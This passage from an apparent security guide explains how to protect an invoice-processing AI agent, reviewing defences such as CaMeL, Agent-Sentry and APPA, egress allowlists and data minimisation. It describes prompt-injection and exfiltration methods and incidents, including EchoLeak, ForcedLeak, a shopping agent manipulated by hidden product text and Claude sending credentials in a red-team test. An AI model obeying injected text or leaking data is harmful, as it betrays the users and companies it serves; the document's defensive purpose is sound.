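An account number that a model extracts from an invoice stays labeled untrusted, even if the model reformats it. A policy lists the arguments that require trusted values, such as the account in a payment, and software blocks any call that uses an untrusted value for one of them. An attacker cannot bypass this check by rewording the invoice, because the check depends only on the labels.

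Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built this idea into an agent system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Ma and colleagues describe it, CaMeL divides the work between two models. For a request to pay a bill, it could go like this:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the file, extracts the payee's account and the amount, and makes the payment.
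2. The second model reads the file and extracts the two values. It can't call any tools. Text in the file may trick it into returning a wrong value, but can't add a step to the program.
3. Before the payment, software checks where the values came from. Under a strict policy it blocks the call, because the account number came from the file.

Ma and colleagues measured both the attacks CaMeL stopped and the tasks it cost. In this table, the first figure in each pair is without a defence and the second is with CaMeL:

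| Model | Tasks completed | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% → 26.3% | 52.4% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% → 28.1% | 34.7% → 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% → 52.6% | 8.7% → 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% → 38.6% | 16.5% → 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% → 40.4% | 1.8% → 0.5% |

With CaMeL, no attack succeeded in the banking tasks on any of the five models, but the agents completed between a third and three-fifths fewer tasks than they otherwise could. With Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 30 percentage points while stopping attacks that had worked in fewer than 2% of cases. That may still be worthwhile if one successful attack is expensive, particularly since Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on that model succeeded far more often.

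Some of the loss in task completion depends on the model rather than the principle. In the travel tasks, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 65% to 10% with CaMeL, whereas GPT-5.4 mini completed 70% with or without it. With better models, this approach may therefore reduce task completion less.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) explains that FIDES, a variation on this idea, also labels values as confidential, which helps to stop leaks. ROPE (2026), another variation, tracks only the sensitive arguments in a call and blocks those whose value comes from untrusted content rather than from the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it let through 4.4% of adapted attacks, and the agent still completed 59.6% of its tasks. This is a much better balance between security and task completion than CaMeL's, but Ma and three other members of the AutoDojo team also developed ROPE, so an independent test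 would be useful.

The invoice company doesn't need any of these systems, which track labels because they have to handle requests nobody foresaw. The company knows in advance which fields a draft contains and where each should come from, so it can build the same restriction into the draft tool and the payment run.

### The genuine bill that a strict rule blocks

Strict rules about where values come from can also block what the user wants. Sequeira and Iqbal describe a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, where the agent finds an account number it has never seen. A rule against account numbers from untrusted files would block the payment, even though the user requested it and the number may appear nowhere else.

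Their own system, Agent-Sentry, tries to let such payments through. It compares a proposed action with records of earlier legitimate runs, and then with a list of known values such as recipients and accounts. If the case is still unclear, a language model compares the action with the user's request and the passage the value came from. The model accepts an account number that appears where a bill would normally print one, and rejects one that comes with a command or a claim of authority.

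On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the two benchmarks behind AutoDojo, the better version of Agent-Sentry blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs when tested on runs it hadn't learned from. The higher figures in Sequeira and Iqbal's summary come from testing on the same runs they used to set the rules. In their comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs.

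Agent-Sentry is much more useful than CaMeL for a general assistant, but it gives up protection where the invoice company needs it most. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but lists the attacker's account instead of the supplier's. The language model can detect that an account number is in the usual place on a bill, but it can't determine whose account it is.

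They also criticise the benchmarks for making the agent get every sensitive detail from the file, arguing that in practice a user would often state the account number and let the agent look up only the amount. The invoice company does something similar when it stores a verified account before the first bill arrives. A strict rule against taking the account number from the invoice is then workable, because the agent can get it from a trusted source.

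The rule still delays some payments, because a new supplier has no account on file and an existing one may really have changed banks. If this affects five invoices a month (an illustrative figure), an employee has to verify the account for each before the company can pay. That is 0.25% of the 2,000 invoices, much smaller than the share of tasks lost with CaMeL.

A list of approved values isn't enough by itself, however. In one of Sequeira and Iqbal's examples, the user sometimes wants to email a colleague, but in another task an attacker tries to make the agent write to that same address. A list must either allow both messages or block both. The company's list of 600 verified accounts has the same limitation, because a genuine account can still belong to the wrong supplier for this bill. The ERP system should therefore use the account of the supplier named on the purchase order.

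### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Some payment systems use digital signatures to prove that a person approved a transaction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets an agent shop on a user's behalf, the user signs a statement of what she wants, then the contents of the cart, and finally the payment. Changing any of these documents afterwards invalidates its signature.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent that follows the protocol and asked it to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. Acting as a dishonest merchant, they hid instructions in a product description to make the agent rank that product first. It did so in all ten trials. In six, the choice clearly contradicted the user's wishes, such as her preferred brand. The signed documents remained valid because a signature proves what the user approved but doesn't show how the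 product came to be ranked first.

In a second attack, a user typed misleading requests to get other customers' data, and the agent disclosed it in two of ten trials. In a typical failure, the agent accepted the user's claim to be somebody else without verifying the identity again. An invoice agent would make a similar mistake if it identified the supplier by the name on the letterhead.

The study used only 30 trials, one shopping request and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its percentages are a poor guide to other systems. But the gap it exposes doesn't depend on the success rate. The protocol let the user reject the shoes before signing, but she would have had to notice that the agent's recommendation was wrong.

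When the company's finance employee releases the weekly payments, her approval is just as valid if one of the accounts on the list belongs to a forger. The company therefore has to keep account numbers taken from invoices off the list it gives her.

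## Which data the agent may read

Four of the invoice agent's five permissions only let it read. Companies tend to grant such permissions freely because reading changes nothing in their systems. But if the agent leaks a price to a competitor, the company can't take it back the way a clerk can delete a false draft. OpenAI also warns that a company can't always undo a disclosure.

The agent also spreads copies of what it reads. When it fetches a purchase order, the harness adds the order to the model's input, which often means sending it to the company that hosts the model. The model may repeat part of the order in its draft. The harness may log the order, and an agent with long-term memory may store it and bring it up while processing another supplier's invoice. Blocking the agent's internet access closes some routes for data to leave the company, but it doesn't remove these copies.

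### One query, narrowed four ways

Suppose the "read purchase order" tool sends this query to the ERP system's database:

```sql
SELECT * FROM purchase_orders;
```

The query returns every detail of every order the company has ever placed, and the model picks out order 4471. A narrower query still gives the agent what it needs for the three-way match:

```sql
SELECT supplier_name, item, quantity, unit_price, department  -- fields
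FROM   purchase_orders
WHERE  order_number = 4471                                    -- record
  AND  status = 'open'
  AND  order_date >= CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '12 months'      -- time
LIMIT  50;                                                    -- volume
```

The record limit lets the agent read only the order named on the invoice, so hidden text can't get it to fetch a rival supplier's prices. The harness fills in the order number after checking that it appears in the message. A forger can still print the number of any open order on a fake invoice. The harness could also compare the sender's address with the one on file for that order's supplier, although this would delay honest suppliers who bill through an outside service.

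The field limit leaves out the supplier's tax number, the buyer's phone number and any notes on negotiations. Payroll is in other tables, which the agent's account can't open. But a field limit doesn't control what people type into the permitted fields. If a buyer enters "chair for Anna Novak, back injury" as the item description, the agent receives health information about her.

The query's volume limit caps the rows returned, but the number of look-ups matters more. The policy check allows one order per run, or about 100 a day. An attacker could get around this by sending 1,000 emails with different order numbers, so the company also needs a daily cap. It might allow 150 runs a day and hold any others for an employee to review (illustrative figures). The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends both data limits and rate limits for agents.

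The time limit keeps the agent from reading orders more than a year old, so a forged invoice can't get it to retrieve old prices. A clerk handles the occasional genuine invoice for an older order. The agent can also read data only until its short-lived token expires.

### A filtered view or an instruction not to look

If the company keeps the broad query and tells the model to ignore tax numbers and other suppliers' orders, the tool still puts all of this data into the model's input. At best, the instruction affects what the model does with the data afterwards.

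A database view is a saved query that programs can use like a table. An administrator could create a view that contains only the five permitted fields and only open orders from the past year, then give the agent's account access to the view but not to the table behind it. If a manipulated model queries a tax number, the database returns an error. If somebody later adds a column to the table, the view excludes it until an administrator adds it there too.

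A view can't enforce all four limits. The database doesn't receive the invoice, so it can't restrict this run to order 4471 on its own. The harness has to supply the order number and count the look-ups. An instruction is still useful where no filter can separate the data, for example in an email that mixes a bill with personal news.

### Private letters in the shared mailbox

Some messages in the invoice mailbox aren't invoices. A former employee with a question about his last payslip might write to the only finance address he can find. The agent has to open a message to learn whether it contains an invoice, so the company can't just tell it to open only invoices.

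The company can sort the mail before the agent reads it. Fixed code could move a message to a separate folder if it has an attachment and contains a number in the company's purchase order format. The agent's account would have access only to that folder, and a clerk would handle the rest. This would delay few additional invoices, because bills without a purchase order go to a clerk anyway.

If fixed code sorts messages too poorly, a small language model could do it instead. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests using small models to categorise and clean data between an agent's steps. The sorting model would still read every message, but it could run on the company's own server, return only "invoice" or "not an invoice", and store nothing. Hidden text could make the model misfile a message,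 but could not make it disclose one.

A genuine invoice email can contain private information too. Replies often include the whole earlier conversation, and files can contain hidden details such as their authors and editing history. The harness can remove both, but it can't easily remove private details from the message itself, such as a supplier's apology for billing late because of surgery.

### Finding duplicates without reading old invoices

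The ERP system's duplicate check misses a second copy of an invoice if someone mistyped the invoice number. To catch that copy, software has to compare the new invoice with old ones, but the model doesn't need to see the old invoices.

The AEPD gives a similar example. A company that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the list and process every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about only that employee.

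A "possible duplicate" tool could work the same way. The harness would pass it the supplier from the purchase order and the number, date and total from the invoice. Fixed code in the ERP system would then look for an earlier invoice from that supplier with the same total in the past 60 days, or with a number that differs by one character. The model would receive only a yes or a no.

Even these answers reveal a little. The AEPD warns that attackers can reconstruct confidential information from many replies that each look harmless. By trying different totals, a manipulated agent could work out what a supplier had recently billed. Limiting the agent to one call per run would make this very slow.

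The ERP system can check for duplicates when the agent saves its draft and show the result only to the clerk, who has to decide what to do about a duplicate anyway. The agent then needs no access to past invoices or to the result of the check. Monthly subscriptions will cause some false alarms. If the system flagged 40 of the 2,000 invoices, the clerk would have two a day to check (illustrative figures).

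### Personal data on scanned invoices

A scan is an image of the whole page, so a tool can't return selected fields from it as a database can. The page may show a self-employed supplier's home address, tax number and signature, or the names of guests on a hotel bill.

The AEPD recommends minimising data for each operation as well as for the whole process. In its example of an agent that answers email, the step that checks a reply's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name. The step that sends the reply needs the name but doesn't have to analyse the text.

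The company can split invoice processing in a similar way. One model reads the scan and fills in a form with the invoice number, date, order number, items, quantities and total. It has no access to the ERP system. A second model matches the form with the purchase order and never receives the scan. The printed bank account number goes directly to the fixed code that compares it with the number on file.

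The first model still reads the whole page, so the company should run it on its own server or use a provider that stores none of the data. Conventional software with a fixed template for each layout would be more private, but it would work poorly on the unfamiliar layouts that justify using an agent. Some personal data will end up in the form. Code can mask tax and phone numbers because they follow known formats, but it will miss some names in item descriptions.

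### The legal rule: data minimisation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how organisations use information about identifiable people. Many invoices concern only companies, but a self-employed electrician's invoice contains her personal data, and a large supplier's may name an employee.

The principle of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The UK GDPR uses the same words, and *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report by the ICO, the British data protection authority, applies them to agents. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The AEPD explains that an organisation has to build in safeguards both when it chooses its technology and when it uses it, taking into account the cost, the state of the art and the risk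 to people. The invoice company should therefore set up its filtered views before the agent's first run.

The ICO describes managing an agent's access to personal information as equivalent to least privilege. The two overlap heavily, but least privilege also protects business secrets such as prices, and data minimisation applies even when nobody misuses the access. If the agent reads the electrician's tax number every month without needing it, the company may be breaking the law even though the number never leaves its systems.

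### What data protection authorities said about agents

*Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, a note by the Turkish law firm Egemenoglu, lists four authorities that had published on agentic AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a report in November 2025. The ICO published a report on 8 January 2026, the AEPD published guidance on 18 February, and the Turkish authority, the KVKK, published guidance on 12 March.

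These documents carry different weight. According to NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK*, the ICO told organisations not to read its report as guidance or formal expectations. The AEPD's document is guidance. In *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the international law firm Freshfields argues that the guidance matters outside Spain because it rests on the GDPR. The firm knew of no comparably detailed guidance from another European authority.

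The ICO says organisations shouldn't give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. It also warns against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers every possible operation. Some of the people the ICO consulted favoured wider access from the start, arguing that an agent with more context learns and performs better. This argument is weaker for the invoice agent, because its permission table already lists what its task needs.

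The AEPD applies the same legal analysis to an agent as to a clerk who does the same work. If the agent processes only the data the clerk already used, for the same purpose, the company doesn't need a new legal basis. If the agent searched through years of invoices that the clerk never consulted, the company would have to justify that additional processing separately.

The AEPD also recommends the "Rule of 2", a cybersecurity rule of thumb under which an agent shouldn't combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and automatic action. The invoice agent has the first two, so a person has to supervise its actions. The base design meets the rule because a clerk and a manager check each draft before it has any effect. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum for security, so meeting it doesn't show that a company complies with the GDPR.

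### APPA: who may receive the data afterwards

An agent that reads only what it needs can still pass it to the wrong person. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, developed a system that also limits who can receive data once the agent has read it. APPA, short for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra, is a form of information-flow control that labels each piece of data with its permitted readers as well as a level of trust. If the agent reads A and then B, its messages can go only to people in both sets:

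permitted recipients = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

Suppose the buyer, the clerk and the sales manager may see a purchase order, while the clerk, the sales manager and the warehouse may see the record of goods received. After reading both, the agent can write only to the clerk and the sales manager. Reading more data can shrink this group but never enlarge it.

Before each tool call, APPA works out who would be in the group after the call, and blocks the call if a recipient would be outside it. If APPA checked only what the agent had read so far, a tool that reads and sends in one step could email a confidential ledger to an outsider before the check took the ledger into account.

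In one test, a user asks the agent to look up an invoice's status and email it to the head of finance, then send a routine update to the whole company. The invoice's reference number contains a confidential code, which the agent could leak by copying it into the second email. Once the agent has read finance data, APPA allows the email to the head of finance but blocks the company-wide one, even if its text is harmless.

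To finish both tasks, the agent can start a branch, which is a temporary copy of the conversation. The branch reads the invoice, emails the head of finance and ends. The invoice never enters the main conversation, so the agent can still write to everybody from there. If the agent needs an answer from the branch in the main conversation, APPA can restrict that answer to a preset form, such as a choice from a fixed list. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that even this answer may be false or reveal something, so the company has to decide who may receive it. APPA can also accept a one-time approval for an exact message, or use an approved program to remove confidential parts.

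The published results cover all 20 office scenarios together, with no separate figure for the invoice test. These are the totals for three models, with 200 runs of each version per model:

| Version | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 88–90% | 0% |
| APPA with an open policy | 90–92.5% | 30–35.5% |

The agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with branches and 56.5% without them. Attacks failed in both cases.

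Kravchenko and colleagues designed these scenarios to exercise APPA's own features, so the results may overstate how well it works. They also tested it on AgentThreatBench, a benchmark by other developers. No attack succeeded in 720 runs, but the agent completed only 64–77% of tasks, compared with 83–98% without APPA. Part of this gap comes from strict scoring, which rejected some correct answers because they lacked an exact phrase.

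The invoice agent can't send messages, so the company can get most of this protection more simply, by having its ERP system show each draft only to people who are allowed to see the related purchase order.

### Retention of prompts, logs and memory

A log of everything the model read and wrote would help someone investigate a false draft, but it would also duplicate much of the mailbox and the purchase orders, possibly with weaker access limits. At 2,000 invoices a month, a year's log would hold the full text of 24,000 runs (illustrative figures). The AEPD says that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data extend to an agent's memory and logs, so the company might have to search all of those runs to answer a request from one electrician.

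According to the AEPD, logs make audits possible and discourage abuse, but they can also become a way to monitor employees. The risk grows when several processes share a language model, because its log then collects personal data from all of them. The AEPD therefore advises that the shared model record only the origin and type of each request, while each process keeps its own log under its own rules.

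The Government of Canada recommends logging the name, time, outcome and parameter types of each tool call, but logging the parameter values only when oversight, security or program integrity requires them. It also recommends keeping the log in a system that the agent can't change. OpenAI advises keeping references and records of decisions while minimising or redacting sensitive content.

For each run, the invoice company's permanent log could record the identifiers of the message, the order and the draft, every tool call, and the policy check's decision. An investigator could then open the invoice in the mailbox and the order in the ERP system. This works only if the mailbox keeps messages for as long as the log is kept and the ERP system keeps earlier versions of orders.

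Some evidence would still be missing, because a model can respond differently to the same input and running the invoice again may not reproduce the error. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text of every run for 30 days in a store that few employees can open, and to keep it longer only if the policy check refused a call or a clerk rejected the draft. The company would then hold about 2,000 ordinary runs at a time instead of 24,000. However, a supplier may take more than 30 days to report a problem, so a company with long payment terms might need a longer period.

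The invoice agent can do without long-term memory because each run handles one message. With memory, one supplier's prices could end up in another supplier's draft, and hidden text from one invoice could influence the next. Memory might help the agent learn details, such as that a supplier prints the order number in the footer, but an employee can add these to the agent's standing instructions instead.

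## Why the agent gets no general internet access

The invoice agent can pass on what it reads during a run, even if its logs are short and its queries are narrow. General internet access would let it send suppliers' prices to any address and read pages that anyone can write. These are separate risks, and a company can remove one without removing the other.

### Text that comes in and data that goes out

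The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that web search can add outside text to the model's input, making indirect prompt injection possible. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, adds that an agent may bring in malware, insecure code, or material under a restrictive licence.

General internet access would give attackers more ways to deceive the invoice agent. The kind of attack wouldn't be new, because the agent already reads mail from strangers. For example, a forged invoice might name a new bank account and refer to a web page that confirms it. An agent that can open the page would find two documents that agree, although the same person wrote both. The forger can also change the page after the company's mail filter has checked the message.

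The risk of data leaking out is easier to miss because browsing looks like reading. To open a page, a program sends the page's address to a server, and that address can contain almost any text, such as a supplier's name and the price of a case of paper. The server's owner can then read that text in the server's log. An address can be 2,000 characters long, which is enough for an ordinary purchase order.

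A company can't give an agent read-only access to the internet as it can to purchase orders. OpenAI lets Codex customers block requests that upload data and allow only those meant for fetching pages. This prevents large uploads, but every fetch still sends an address, which can contain data. *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, by the security firm PromptArmor, points out that an address can carry the answers to a Google form, so an agent can send data to whoever made the form just by fetching that address.

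OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that browsing in ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's own network. This makes it harder to send data out, but injected text can still arrive in a stored page or an uploaded file, and OpenAI warns that it could affect the accuracy of a response. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes the company as saying that data might also still leak through connected apps or undiscovered techniques.

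### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a name for the combination that makes data theft easy. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Applied to the invoice agent, his argument runs as follows:

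1. To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent with all three features.
2. The invoice agent has to read untrusted content, because anyone may send the company a bill.
3. It has to read private data, because it can't match an invoice without the prices on the purchase order.
4. It can save a draft without contacting anyone outside the company.
5. The company should therefore remove outward communication, since this blocks the theft and leaves the work intact.

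Past attacks support this conclusion. Willison lists reported cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Some of these companies build the models themselves, yet they found it easier to block that route than to make the model ignore the injected text. When OpenAI made Lockdown Mode widely available in June 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that it looked "really good". But he warns that vendors can't protect a customer who combines tools from different sources, because the dangerous combination then exists only in that customer's own setup.

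The first premise has a small gap, because a person can carry the data out. If a manipulated agent writes another supplier's price into a draft and a clerk pastes the draft into a reply, the price leaves the company without the agent making any connection. The draft tool makes this less likely by offering the model a fixed list of reasons instead of a free-text note.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule much like the one the AEPD recommends. An agent shouldn't combine all three of these properties in one session unless it works under supervision: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes inside the company. The invoice agent changes the ERP system each time it saves a draft, so it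 needs the clerk's and the manager's checks even with no internet connection.

Meta's example is an email assistant, which can meet the rule by giving up any one of the properties. It could accept messages only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages only after a person has checked them. The first option is weak for invoices because criminals take over real suppliers' email accounts, and the second would make the three-way match impossible.

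Meta also allows an agent to switch properties partway through a session, but only in one direction. For example, an agent could use the web first and lose its connection before it opens any internal system. Letting the invoice agent visit a supplier's website before it reads the order would still be risky, because the invoice may already contain confidential prices, and anything the agent picked up from the website would stay in the model's input and could corrupt the draft.

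Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Giving an agent write access to all 600 suppliers' records would still be a bad idea, even if the agent had no outside connection.

### Ways out that don't look like browsing

Taking away the agent's browser closes only one exit. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can pass on stolen data, including one that loads an image or merely shows a user a link. For the invoice agent, the company has to consider at least these routes:

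| Route | How data could leave | What the base design does |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The agent writes to an outside address | Gives the agent no tool for sending mail |
| Links | The agent puts data in a link, and a clerk clicks on it | Shows drafts as plain text, without working links |
| Images that load by themselves | The program that displays the draft requests a picture from an address containing data | Shows drafts as plain text, without pictures |
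| Web searches | The query goes to a search company | Gives the agent no search tool |
| Software downloads | The request carries data, or the downloaded program sends it | Has employees install all software beforehand |
| Another agent | The agent passes data to one that has internet access | Gives the agent no way to message other agents |

Images deserve the most attention because they load without a click. The request for the image also comes from the clerk's computer when she opens the draft, so a block on the agent's own network wouldn't stop it, and the program that displays the agent's output needs its own limit.

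Software downloads matter mainly for agents that write and run code. In Codex, setup scripts install software with full internet access, and OpenAI turns the connection off by default before the agent starts. Customers who need downloads later can choose a preset list of about 70 domains, which includes GitHub and the main domains of Google and Microsoft. Anyone with a GitHub account can store files there, so a domain allowed for downloads can also receive data. The invoice agent doesn't need to install anything, so its list of allowed domains can leave out every download site.

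The route through another agent is the hardest to trace. Clinton's incident agent got another agent to write a code change. Similarly, an invoice agent without a browser could get a colleague's research agent to open a web page, if that agent accepted requests from it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring, so a compromised agent could use one to send data out unnoticed.

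### How an egress allowlist works

An egress allowlist is a list of the outside destinations that the agent's environment may contact, with all others blocked. For the fictional company it could work like this:

1. The company runs the harness and its tools in an isolated environment whose network has a single exit. The exit leads to a proxy, a program on a separate machine that forwards requests.
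2. When a tool needs an outside system, it sends its request to the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the exact destination and the type of request with the list.
4. If they match an entry, the proxy attaches the credential for that system and forwards the request.
5. If they don't, the proxy refuses the request and logs it.

The agent must not control the proxy. Clinton requires that the agent's environment can neither reconfigure nor bypass it, since injected text could otherwise tell the agent to add a destination. In Codex, OpenAI applies the destination rules to every script and program that a command starts, because an agent could otherwise get around them by writing a short program that makes the connection. Looking up a destination's name also sends a query to an outside server, which can carry data, so the proxy should do the lookups itself and only for names on the list.

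Each allowlist entry should name one exact host. PromptArmor warns against wildcards, which cover every address under a parent domain. A developer who wants the agent to reach one storage folder at Amazon or Microsoft might allow the whole cloud service, where any customer, including the attacker, can rent an address.

The company also has to check that the block works. OpenAI advises testing both normal use and plausible bypasses at the boundary. Even Anthropic, an AI company, missed some cases of internet access when it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had it, and found a further set of runs with access afterward. The invoice company could run a small daily program inside the agent's environment that tries to reach an unlisted address and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

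### What invoice processing needs from outside

Some parts of invoice processing depend on outside information. The company may want to check a supplier's tax number, convert a foreign currency, receive invoices over an electronic network, or collect them from a supplier's website. The agent doesn't need internet access for these tasks, because each is a fixed exchange that an ordinary program can carry out without letting the model choose the destination or compose the message.

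Many tax authorities let a business confirm that a supplier's tax number is valid. A program in the ERP system can send the country code and number from the supplier master file, then store the answer as "valid" or "not valid". If the agent supplied the number, a manipulated model could hide data in it. The danger is small because only the tax authority would receive that data, but there is no reason to accept it.

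A scheduled program can download the day's exchange rates every morning and save them in the ERP system. Fixed code then uses them to convert the invoice amounts. The download request is the same each day whatever invoices have arrived, so it can't reveal anything about them.

**E-invoicing network.** Some suppliers send structured electronic invoices through a network instead of emailing PDFs. A service provider can receive these for the company and deliver them to the shared mailbox. If the network expects a reply, a program can send the invoice's identifier and one of a few status codes, such as "received" or "rejected". The reply shouldn't have a comment field, because a comment could include prices.

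Suppliers such as telephone and energy companies often make customers download their bills from an online portal. A separate program can log in to each portal once a day, collect new files and put them in the mailbox. The agent never sees the login details and never follows links in emails that say a bill is ready. This is safer because a forger can send such emails too.

The text that comes back through the last two services is as untrusted as any other invoice, because the services control only what goes out and where it goes.

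With 15 supplier portals (an illustrative figure), the complete list could look like this:

| Who connects | Destination | What goes out | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's environment | Mail server | A request for one message | The message and its attachment |
| Agent's environment | ERP system | The calls in the permission table | Order, goods received, list of accounts |
| Agent's environment | Model provider | The model's input | The model's output |
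| Fixed program | Tax authority | Country code, tax number on file | Valid or not valid |
| Fixed program | Publisher of exchange rates | The same request every day | The day's rates |
| Fixed program | E-invoicing provider | Invoice identifier, status code | New invoices |
| Fixed program | 15 supplier portals | Login, request for new files | New invoices |

The agent's environment can reach three destinations, and it would need all three even if the company had no foreign suppliers, electronic invoices or portals. The fixed programs run elsewhere under their own accounts, so a manipulated agent can't use their connections. The exact fields would depend on each outside service. Someone has to update the programs when a portal changes its login page. If that became too much work, a clerk could download the bills from the less important portals by hand.

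### Permitted destinations that leaked

An allowlist is only as safe as the destinations on it. In 2025, researchers found serious flaws in two widely used business assistants. In both, data could leave through an address the vendor had approved.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a user's email and files but couldn't send email. The program that displayed its answers loaded images automatically, but only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so the list in effect allowed access to servers anywhere on the internet. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the security company Aim Security combined this with other flaws so that one email from outside could make Copilot leak internal data without a click from the user.

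Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public announcement in June. According to SC Media, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection used to take data from a working AI product. That claim seems overstated, because Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral also classify Copilot's mixing of outside email with internal documents as a breach of AC-6, the NIST control on least privilege.

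The other flaw, ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer data. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma Security, which found the flaw, told the trade site Salesforce Ben that anyone could have bought the domain. The buyer could then have received data at an address that Salesforce's software still trusted. According to The Hacker News (2025), outsiders could plant instructions through an online sales enquiry form. Such a form is about as open to strangers as an invoice mailbox.

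Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the vulnerability on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing trusted addresses more strictly on 8 September. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain.

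Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API because the product can't run without the model. But the same API accepts file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that an outside researcher made Claude upload a user's files to another account, using a file that contained hidden instructions and that account's key. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now has a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

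Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because it opens every function at that address. For the invoice company, this applies most directly to the three destinations the agent needs. If the company rents its mailbox and ERP system as cloud services, the same addresses may serve thousands of other customers, including criminals. The proxy should therefore attach the company's credentials, reject any others, and allow only the functions the agent uses.

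Supplier portals carry the same risk as ForcedLeak, because suppliers go out of business and their domains lapse. If a stranger bought one of those domains, the download program would send the stranger the company's login the next morning. An employee should be responsible for each portal's allowlist entry, confirm at set intervals who controls the domain, and remove the entry when the company stops buying from that supplier.

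### Is the allowlist the strongest control?

Clinton calls egress allowlisting the "strongest control against prompt injection". He argues that an attacker who has taken over an agent still has to get the data out, and can't if the agent can reach only destinations the company has chosen. EchoLeak and the Cowork leak show that data can still escape, because an approved destination may pass it on.

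Anthropic reports that single prompt injection attempts succeeded against its own model, Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of the time on a public benchmark. The rate rose to around 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. A correctly built allowlist, by contrast, blocks an unlisted destination however many times an attacker tries.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee and asked for help running a prepared prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

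Claude's defences work largely by checking whether an action fits what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction themselves. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too. In its view, only limits on the environment work in such a case, namely an egress control that blocks the transfer and a file restriction that keeps the agent from reaching the credentials.

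The exercise is good evidence that a company can't leave this job to the model. It is weaker evidence that the allowlist is the strongest control, because Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the prompt with an allowlist, and the file restriction would have been enough on its own. All 25 runs also used the same prompt. The invoice agent is less exposed to this particular trick because it starts when a message arrives, not when an employee pastes in a request.

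Clinton's claim seems right about stopping data theft by an agent that must read both private data and strangers' text, but it goes too far as a claim about prompt injection in general. Even against data theft, withholding data from the agent is at least as strong a defense when the task allows it, since the agent can't send a price it never received. The allowlist doesn't prevent injected text from arriving or corrupting a draft. It also can't stop a wrong payment, which needs no internet access. To prevent wrong payments, the company relies on taking every account number from the supplier master file.

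The block barely limits the invoice agent, since none of its five permissions uses the web. A clerk who wants to look up a new supplier online can do it from her own computer. A general assistant would lose more, and OpenAI itself says that most ChatGPT users don't need Lockdown Mode. The same block would not suit a research agent that had to read the open web. Under Meta's rule, the company would instead keep private data away from that agent.

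## Separation of duties and human approval

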